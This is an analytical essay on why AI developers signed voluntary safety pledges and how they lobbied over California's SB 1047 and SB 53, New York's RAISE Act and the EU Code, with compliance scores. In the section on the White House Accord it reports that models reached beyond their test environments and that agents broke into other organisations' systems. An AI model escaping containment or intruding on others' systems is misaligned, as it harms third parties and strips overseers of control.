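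OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it gave the companies that built the underlying models a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told TIME it had supported putting these models in a separate category. Larger companies had asked for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved.

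In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. He could defend both positions because the licences would cover only the most powerful systems, while the European drafts also covered the chatbots OpenAI was already selling. But no American licensing bill was close to passing, so his request for licensing carried little risk for the company.

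That November, after lobbying by Mistral AI among others, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the most general models with voluntary codes of conduct. The proposal largely failed. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul Commitments were announced, so the companies cannot have signed in Seoul to prevent the Act. They could still hope to influence the detailed code of practice that officials had yet to write.

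### The letters on California's SB 1047

California was a better target for pre-emption. Also on 21 May 2024, the state senate passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", much the same as a safety framework, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. They would also have needed outside audits and a way to shut a model down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" that still needed work.

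Meta objected to California's SB 1047 in late June, five weeks after Seoul. This was the company's first public comment on state AI regulation, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an edition of POLITICO's California newsletter. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and said industry and governments were still working out which tests to use, the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Yet at Seoul, Meta had promised to assess its models for severe risks and set thresholds for them. Its objection is compatible with that pledge only because the Seoul text lets Meta choose the tests and judge the results, whereas a court could have judged them under SB 1047.

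Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters report by Nidumolu. OpenAI waited until 21 August, a few days before the final votes, to state its position. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security and a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation (OpenAI (2024)). He listed several international agreements as evidence that the federal government was already acting, along with the voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from leading developers, "including OpenAI". He mentioned the Seoul Declaration, which governments signed, but not the Seoul Commitments, which OpenAI had signed three months earlier.

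Later in the letter, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, including its voluntary commitments. He seems to have merged two things, since the companies made the commitments three months before the order and a company cannot sign an executive order. He said the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices" and helped to standardise safety work across the industry. The letter supports three of the six explanations, since Kwon suggested that the pledge had required little change, said that it had helped set an industry baseline, and used it to argue against a bill.

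Kwon also named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The other two concerned research computing and education. As he described them, none would have put a safety duty on OpenAI. Preferring federal action to SB 1047 meant the company would have no binding rule for the time being, whatever it hoped Congress would do later. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)).

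Trade groups were more direct. In a *Floor Alert* (2024) sent to legislators on behalf of a coalition, the California Chamber of Commerce called for a national approach to avoid fragmented rules, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. The Chamber (2024) again pointed to its members' support for those commitments in a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The groups behind that letter included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents companies including Amazon, Google and Meta.

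These letters show that the industry used the pledges to argue against a law, but it is less clear that anyone foresaw this use when signing. The words "which is why" are the closest thing in them to an admission that companies signed a pledge to avoid state regulation. But the first companies made the White House commitments about seven months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and a lobbyist has an incentive to describe an old decision in a way that helps with the current bill.

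### Anthropic's use of the same pledge

Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 also cite voluntary pledges, but as a reason to pass a law. In July 2024, the company wrote that the bill's protocols resembled the frameworks that it and 15 other companies had promised in Seoul to publish (Anthropic (2024)). It had applied its own framework to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable. It also thought private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk without regulation.

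Anthropic nevertheless refused to support the bill as written. It wanted to require each large developer to publish a framework, but to let the company decide the contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to write or follow its framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic also wanted to remove the bill's proposed new regulator.

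Anthropic's proposals would have replaced a strict bill with a milder one that codified what the company already did, so a sceptic could describe them as a form of pre-emption. The liability proposal doesn't fit that description very well, because Anthropic sold powerful models and was volunteering to pay a share of the damages if one of them contributed to a disaster.

Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (Anthropic (2024)). He complained that some developers still had no framework, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests. If the law required only publication, he warned, a company could adopt very weak practices and face only "the very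 soft incentive of public disapproval". This was also the main weakness of the Seoul Commitments, which Anthropic had signed. He answered the argument for waiting for a federal law by saying he doubted that Congress would act in time.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. His stated reasons did not depend on the voluntary pledges. Senator Scott Wiener responded in a press release that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The pre-emption explanation predicts that companies will use pledges to argue against laws. Some did, but nothing shows that this argument changed Newsom's mind.

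### OpenAI's proposal to accept a signature as compliance

OpenAI made a more specific request in March 2025, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It suggested that companies could work voluntarily with the federal government on testing and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. The theory of pre-emption describes this kind of exchange, in which companies offer voluntary cooperation for protection from binding rules.

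OpenAI made a similar offer to California in August, when Wiener was promoting a new bill, SB 53. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked him to treat developers as compliant with state requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had just announced that it would sign the Code and already had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) repeated its warning about a patchwork of state rules.

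Part of this request was reasonable. Governments often recognise each other's standards, and the EU Code requires more of developers than SB 53 did in several respects. Lehane also pointed out that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need classified knowledge. But he asked for recognition on the basis of signing, and a regulator would normally want evidence that the company was meeting the standard. With this exemption, the law would have applied mainly to developers that had refused to sign anything. The federal agreement was also voluntary, and the schemes were not equivalent, because European regulators receive developers' safety documents in private while SB 53 would make developers publish theirs.

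nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage". That seems about right as a description of its effect. Lehane did not mention the Seoul Commitments, but he wanted a signature on one scheme to excuse a company from another, and his letter is the best single piece of evidence that OpenAI saw voluntary agreements as a way to avoid binding rules. It dates from 15 months after Seoul, when the company was facing many more state bills. California's final law lets a state office accept equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents. Signing the EU Code doesn't count.

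### The laws that turned frameworks into a duty

California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower" than the earlier bill. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who reveal serious risks, but it creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

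Supporters of SB 53 based their case on the companies' pledges. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the bill as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, used nearly the same words when announcing it. In a letter of support, Encode (2025) cited the Seoul Commitments and reassured lawmakers that the new duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

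Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A Meta spokesman called the bill "a step" towards balanced regulation, though he wanted improvements (TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*). OpenAI did not endorse the bill before it passed. Some trade groups, including Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, although the California Chamber's coalition had told Newsom a year earlier that it would support a bill that built on federal standards.

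New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's, then signed the act in December. OpenAI and Anthropic then both expressed support and also asked for a federal law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026.

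The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that sign it must write a safety framework. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The table compares these texts on four points.

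| Text | Framework | Holding back a dangerous model | Outside checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul Commitments** | Published | Promised | Optional | None |
| **SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed** | Published in edited form | Required | Annual audit | Civil penalties and possible liability for disasters |
| **SB 53** | Published | Not required by the state | Optional | Up to $1 million per violation |
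| **RAISE Act, as amended** | Published | Not required by the state | Optional | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **EU AI Act, through the Code** | Sent to regulators | Required if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Expected in most cases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws made the easiest part of the Seoul Commitments, publishing a framework, binding but left out the hardest, the pledge to pause. California now requires developers to publish a framework, but the pause pledge is legally binding only if a company writes it into its own. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is almost the same freedom to revise that the companies kept in Seoul. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would both have given states some power to stop a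 dangerous release, and industry opposition faded once that power was gone.

Europe is a partial exception. Several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a Code that requires them to hold back a model if its risks are unacceptable. But each company makes the first judgement of whether they are, and the AI Act would have applied to these developers even if they had not signed.

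Under these laws, a safety framework also serves as a compliance document. OpenAI's governance framework now describes its safety protocols in the terms of California's law, according to CIO Dive. When a company covered by such a law publishes a framework on time, outsiders can no longer tell whether it is keeping its promise or obeying the law.

### Money on both sides

Campaign spending is a better guide than letters to how much a company cares about a law, because a letter costs almost nothing to send. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million in commitments. The network wants a single national framework and opposes most state regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act,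 who was running for Congress. Around the same time, Meta set up its own committees, including one for California, and put tens of millions of dollars into them.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes federal override of state law unless strong federal rules replace it.

Brockman spent his own money, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor and not a Seoul signatory, so the spending does not directly show the companies' motives. It does suggest that the voluntary pledges had not removed the threat of regulation, because otherwise nobody would have needed to raise $100 million to fight state laws. Political spending gives companies another way to reduce that threat, and so less reason to keep an expensive pledge, even if no company openly connects the two.

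Anthropic's donation is hard to reconcile with the idea that it signed the pledges to avoid a law, because a company with that motive would not normally pay to elect people who want one.

### What late support for regulation could mean

OpenAI appeared to soften its position on regulation in 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it strongly supported SB 1119, a bill on the safety of children who use companion chatbots. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic also backed some of California's bills that year.

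SB 1119 is weak evidence of why companies signed the Seoul Commitments because it deals with a different problem. OpenAI also wrote that the bill built on measures it had long supported, so complying may not have been much of a burden. OpenAI's call for national rules is more relevant. Recent incidents may have frightened its leaders, but the company also had a commercial reason to change its position even if they were no more worried than before.

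A company can save money by supporting a strict federal law if that law overrides several state ones. Suppose complying with one state's law costs a company 10 a year and complying with a stricter federal law would cost 20. If only one state has a law, the company should oppose the federal one. If three states have different laws that together cost 30, replacing them all with the federal law saves the company 10. By September 2026 three large states had frontier AI laws, and more might follow. OpenAI had been asking for federal rules since at least 2023 and had consistently objected to separate state ones, so a wish for one national rule explains its record better than a recent change of mind about regulation. A useful test would be whether OpenAI supports a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place.

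Anthropic would have preferred federal legislation, but it gave SB 1047 qualified support and endorsed SB 53. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1. The likeliest explanations are sincere concern and the wish to bind rivals.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without a law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that mandatory disclosure would create a level playing field. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would make the same argument. SB 53 requires little that Anthropic was not already doing, and it would have cost a rival without a safety framework more. Anthropic's support for the bill therefore doesn't show whether it wanted safer development or an advantage over rivals. Its 2024 liability proposal is better evidence of sincerity,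 because it would have exposed Anthropic to the same claims as other developers. Even so, a company that believed its safeguards were the best in the industry might expect to lose less in court than its rivals.

### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

In February 2024, the British government accepted that the most powerful models would eventually need binding rules, but argued that legislating before it understood the risks could produce ineffective or quickly outdated measures. It relied on voluntary commitments in the meantime. After Labour won the election that July, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would turn the companies' testing agreements into law. Two years later, the government had still not introduced such a bill. Ministers had other reasons to delay, including wanting to attract AI investment, so the pledges may have served as an excuse for the delay without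 causing it.

Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which he wrote at the Paris summit in February 2025, that pledges prepare the way for law. He points to airlines, which adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators built formal rules on them. A trial period shows lawmakers which rules are workable, and they could easily choose bad ones for a technology as new as AI. Pledges may also have legal force before any new statute exists. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that most developers adopt can become the standard for judging the rest.

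Wildeford also gives reasons to doubt that AI will follow this path. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems can go from guessing to outperforming people on a task in two or three years. Regulators usually learn from failures, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no second chance. Companies can also drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient. In early 2025, for example, Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. He concludes that pledges are a good start but will probably have to become binding.

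California's experience supports the view that pledges help prepare for law, since SB 53 passed a year later on the argument that it merely codified what companies had promised. It also gives some support to the opposing view, that pledges pre-empt law. If lawmakers start from the companies' own frameworks, the companies have effectively written the first draft, and a legislator who wants more must explain why voluntary practice is not enough. Encode's reassurance that SB 53 asked for less than companies already did was probably a good way to win votes, but it treated existing practice as an upper limit. Pre-emption can mean a weaker law as well as no law, so the pledges may have pre-empted stronger rules in California even though they helped a law pass, and even if no signatory intended it.

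The two views are less opposed than they sound, because the pledges probably made a mild law easier to pass and a strict one harder. The size of their effect is uncertain because SB 53 also followed an expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and Wiener had learned from the first attempt which provisions attracted the most opposition.

Some of the lawmakers behind these laws still see a use for voluntary agreements. On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for slowing the pace of development. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called coordinated efforts of this kind "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They wanted the agreement alongside legislation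 because AI was advancing faster than governments could act, which is also the main reason Wildeford gives for not relying on pledges for long.

### The White House Accord

Less than four weeks later, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Over the preceding months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

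Infosecurity Magazine summarises the four layers of control described in the two-page text. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

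The Accord's provisions on outside checks go further than those in the Seoul Commitments, but its published summary contains nothing comparable to the pause pledge. The companies gave the state lawmakers an agreement on auditing instead of the one the lawmakers had requested on the pace of development.

Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution", according to Mint, but it creates no legal requirements. He had resisted calls for new safety rules, and he told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signing is therefore a useful test of whether companies make pledges to head off legislation. The president was already unlikely to approve a strict federal law, so the companies had little to gain that week from a pledge meant to prevent one.

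The signing looks more like Lyon's case of a government that offers publicity for a voluntary scheme in place of a law. The companies also needed to repair their reputations after the break-ins, and refusing an invitation from the president could have hurt firms that depend on federal contracts and export decisions. They could deal with both problems by signing an agreement that required little immediate change and had no penalties.

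The companies may still have signed to head off state laws, which legislatures were still passing, or action by a future Congress or president who might be less friendly to them. OpenAI had spent more than a year asking for national arrangements to count in place of state ones, so it could reasonably hope that an accord with the president would strengthen its argument. However, the Accord includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already asked for binding rules. The signatures alone cannot show which of these considerations mattered. If companies began citing the Accord as a reason to delay or override the state laws, especially as New York's takes effect in January 2027, that would be strong evidence that they signed to pre-empt regulation.

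## Who signed, who refused, and what signing cost

The six companies that signed the White House Accord, and most of their rivals, had received several similar requests since 2023. When a company accepts one text and declines another, outsiders learn something about which terms it objects to. The table compares the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses safety practices twice a year. The last column covers the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers answer a long questionnaire about risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

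| Developer | Detailed framework before Seoul | Seoul Commitments | EU Code of Practice | G7 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | September 2023 | Signed | Signed | Filed |
| **OpenAI** | December 2023 | Signed | Signed | Filed |
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Filed |
| **Meta** | No | Signed | Declined | Not filed |
| **xAI** | No | Signed | Safety chapter only | Not filed |
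| **Mistral AI** | No | Signed | Signed | Not filed |
| **Zhipu (now Z.ai)** | No | Signed | No public position | Based outside the G7 |
| **DeepSeek** | No | Not signed | No public position | Based outside the G7 |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | No | Not signed | No public position | Based outside the G7 |

Of the six Western developers, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a detailed framework before Seoul. The same three were the only ones to file a G7 report, and all three signed the whole EU Code. If early frameworks and G7 reports were unrelated, there would be a one in twenty chance of the same three companies having both. These companies may take safety more seriously than Meta, xAI and Mistral. But a company that has already written down its safety practices can also answer another questionnaire with little extra work, so the pattern fits just as well with the explanation that companies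 signed because it took little effort.

Meta's decision not to sign the EU Code is the only outright refusal in the table. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul pledge, but it is unclear whether the organisers approached either company, and DeepSeek was little known in May 2024.

### What the pledge added to existing practice

Three of the sixteen original signatories already had a safety framework. For two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, even the pledge to pause largely repeated an earlier promise. In its framework, Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI had said in its own that it would not release a model whose risk after safeguards was above "medium", or develop it further if the risk was above "high".

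Google DeepMind's case is less clear because its framework was four days old when the company signed in Seoul. Google did not expect to have the framework fully working until early 2025, around the time of the summit in France, so it was promising to carry out a plan. If the approaching Seoul summit prompted Google to write the framework, then writing it was part of what signing required.

The other thirteen companies had to write a framework from scratch or build one from more general policies, such as those that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had described before Bletchley. Three months after Seoul, METR still counted only the same three detailed frameworks. So fewer than a fifth of the original signatories could have signed simply because they were already doing what they promised. If the others also signed because it demanded little of them, they must have expected a framework to take little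 work, or expected only minor consequences for not producing one.

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety testing, but a made-up example shows how delaying a release can cost more than employing a safety team. Suppose a company employs 30 people to write its framework, test its models and maintain its safeguards, at $500,000 each per year including computing, or $15 million in total. Suppose a new model adds $50 million a month to the company's sales. If testing delays the release by three months, the delay costs $150 million in sales, ten times the team's annual cost. If sales from new models then grow fivefold, the same delay costs $750 million, while the number of testers may hardly change.

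A company needs staff to meet the Seoul commitments, but it doesn't have to accept any particular delay, because it chooses its own tests and thresholds. It could sign in May 2024, pay only for a small team at first, and face the larger cost later, when unfinished tests were holding up a valuable release.

Protecting model weights from theft can also be expensive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories of the EU Code may need time to implement its cybersecurity measures, which suggests that some did not yet meet that standard.

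### Signatories behind the frontier

Some signatories arguably didn't need even the small team, because the pledge covers only frontier models and several companies on the list were not building any. Two months before Seoul, Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and the remaining company had turned to selling AI services to businesses. IBM, Samsung Electronics and Naver made their own models, but these were behind the leading ones.

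These companies had almost nothing to lose by signing, and they may have gained more than the leaders did, since the list placed them alongside OpenAI and Google. This fits the explanations that developers signed to improve their reputations and because the pledges were easy to keep. It is harder to square with the wish for an industry baseline, because Samsung was not about to overtake OpenAI, so its promise gave OpenAI little protection.

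The hosts also had reasons to want these companies to sign. In its announcement, the British government stressed that the signatories came from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and a list of only the leading developers would have been mostly American. Samsung and Naver, both South Korean, would also have found it awkward to turn down their own government.

### Meta and the EU Code

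Signing the EU Code of Practice is also voluntary, but signatories have to deal with a regulator. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter resembles the Seoul Commitments, and it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Following the Code brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than showing compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

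Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories are on the Commission's list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the other eleven are not listed. Some of the eleven may not offer a model in Europe that the law covers, so little can be inferred from most of these absences.

Meta openly refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He warned that this overreach would hold back AI development in Europe.

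Meta evidently thought signing would leave it worse off than refusing, even though refusing did not exempt it from the Act and meant giving up the lighter treatment that signatories can expect.

Meta may have objected mainly to the copyright chapter, since authors had sued it over the books it used to train its models. But xAI called that chapter's provisions overreach and still signed the chapter on safety. Meta could have done the same, so it must have either objected to the safety chapter as well or wanted to avoid any association with the Code.

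The Code's safety chapter contains duties similar to those Meta accepted in Seoul, but European officials can check whether a company has carried them out. This difference, along with Meta's objections to California's SB 1047, suggests that Meta will make safety promises as long as it judges its own performance. If so, it probably did not sign in Seoul to constrain itself or to secure an enforced baseline. Its leaders may still care about preventing disasters while distrusting a particular regulator.

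xAI's choice is harder to interpret. Perhaps safety was the part of the Code it believed in, or perhaps it expected that chapter to be the cheapest to follow.

Mistral signed both texts, but the Future of Life Institute finds that its leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, so sincere concern is an unlikely reason for either signature. As a French company with customers across Europe, Mistral could not avoid the AI Act, and signing the Code was the easiest way to comply. Every other company that sells advanced models in Europe had the same incentive, so signing the Code is weaker evidence of a company's motives than refusing to sign.

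American companies also had to consider their own government, which accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. Meta's refusal suited Washington, but six other American companies signed the full Code. They may have cared more about the Commission, which could fine them, than about their own government's objections.

### Two pledges in China

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the pledge in Seoul, but seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a similar domestic pledge in December 2024. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised this pledge, called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it because he finds the wording very similar and in places identical. Both pledges include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal arrangements for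 safety.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese text does not focus on red lines, the thresholds beyond which a company promises to stop. It covers data and infrastructure security in more detail, and it includes open-source models, in which Chinese developers are especially competitive. Its signatories promised to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards. Part of this was already law. Since August 2023, China had required companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

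Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also says China tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea before accepting the original. For example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

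DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a pledge backed by their own government but not a similar one backed by the British and South Korean governments. This is some evidence that the sponsor matters more than the content. But the domestic pledge was also easier to keep because it had no red lines, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

The Chinese companies seem less likely to have signed to prevent regulation. The same alliance had helped produce an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The companies that signed in December 2024 therefore had reason to expect more rules, though they may have hoped to influence them. Five more companies signed a revised version of the 2024 pledge in July 2025. It added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields", which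 brought it a little closer to the subject of the Seoul pledge.

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments in February 2025, days before the deadline for publishing a framework. DeepSeek's new model had drawn the world's attention to Chinese AI a few weeks earlier, and the Paris summit was about to begin, so signing then would have brought good publicity. The timing is easier to explain as an attempt to improve the two companies' reputations than as a long-planned change in how they handled risk.

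Zhipu may be different. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader among the nine companies in the index to sign an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Zhipu says it is working towards AGI, so signing could have embarrassed him with investors or customers. That makes the letter better evidence of concern than Zhipu's signature in Seoul, though he may also have wanted to raise the company's profile abroad.

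### A different host and a different text

The host of the February 2026 summit had other priorities, and many of the Seoul signatories signed a text about other subjects. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, names eleven of the companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Four were Indian, and the other seven had also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

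The companies promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use AI before the next summit, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised better tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures. The text contains no thresholds or pledge to pause. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that it made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, still told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign.

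These promises suited companies that wanted to sell more AI in India. Cohere used the summit to launch models that work in more than 70 languages, and Anthropic announced that it would develop locally relevant tests with Indian organisations. That week, separately from the pledge, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a new data-centre business run by the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. Anthropic also opened an office in Bengaluru and said India had become its second-largest market, and Google promoted its plan for a $15 billion AI hub in the country. A company with that much at stake would have had good reason to sign a harmless text for the Indian government.

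Executives still talked about danger. Sam Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime, but the document his company signed was about usage statistics and language tests.

A company that sincerely fears catastrophe could still sign such a text, because it loses nothing by promising to test its models in Hindi. But such a company might also be expected to complain that safety had disappeared from the agenda. Anthropic had done so a year earlier, when Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and said the next one should not repeat the mistake. Anthropic then signed in New Delhi, where the official text covered severe risks even less. It may have valued India's goodwill, or decided that refusing would achieve nothing.

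If companies sign mainly to please the host, they should care little about the subject of a pledge, and the host's own companies should be prominent among the signatories. Both were true in New Delhi, and the Korean companies Samsung and Naver had signed in Seoul. The American government acted similarly. It did not sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, under which cooperation was voluntary and non-binding, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

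Companies do not sign everything that governments propose. Meta declined to sign the EU Code, and Meta, xAI and Mistral have not filed a G7 report, although all three are based in G7 countries. Summit hosts want a successful ceremony, so they have reason to propose only what companies are likely to accept, which may partly explain why companies seem willing to sign anything.

The goodwill of the host governments and the light obligations in the text are probably enough to explain why most companies signed, but not why some did more than others before signing. All sixteen original signatories could please the British and South Korean governments by signing in Seoul, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind arrived with a detailed framework.

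## How well signatories kept their pledges, by the published scores

Several groups have scored how well companies kept the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul Commitments. A total score is weak evidence of motive, because a company can keep a promise for any of the six reasons. Comparing the promises companies kept with those they neglected is more useful.

### The White House commitments

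The most detailed scores come from Wang and colleagues, whose 30 yes-or-no indicators follow the wording of the commitments almost exactly. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), Amazon and Meta (67 each), and IBM (53). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent.

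Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them before the whole team settled the rest. About half of the answers were yes, so random answers in that proportion would have matched about half the time. The scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements mainly on vague wording. They could not say exactly what a company must do to "protect children", so they gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned that point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

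Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a decision on one indicator accounts for OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. The gap between these two companies and the bottom half of the list is far too large for one decision to explain.

The averages for the eight commitments vary almost as much as the scores for companies:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Watermarking and other marks of origin** | 92% |
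| **Public reporting** | 64% |
| **Research on societal risks** | 55% |
| **Sharing information on risks** | 53% |
| **Red-teaming** | 35% |
| **AI for society's greatest challenges** | 35% |
| **Rewards for outsiders who report faults** | 34% |
| **Security of model weights** | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking score is inflated because companies whose models produce no sound or images received full marks. The eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

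Weight security has two average scores because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The average is 22.9 per cent if Palantir scored all three points, as shown in the detailed table, and about 17 per cent if it was among eleven companies that scored zero, as stated in the text. Weight security has the lowest average either way.

Companies that signed early did better. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. (The individual scores in the paper's text give about 43 per cent for the September group, again mainly because of Palantir.) Among electric utilities, too, early joiners did more than late ones.

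The early signatories' higher average score may reflect their position as large developers at the frontier more than their early signing. Six of the seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and none of the later signatories did. Forum members averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. Its score supports this explanation, but Inflection is a poor test case because it had lost most of its staff by then.

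The large developers' higher scores fit the pre-emption explanation, because a binding law would have affected them most. But they would also score well if they were already doing most of what the pledge asked. Wang and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, suggesting that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the gap.

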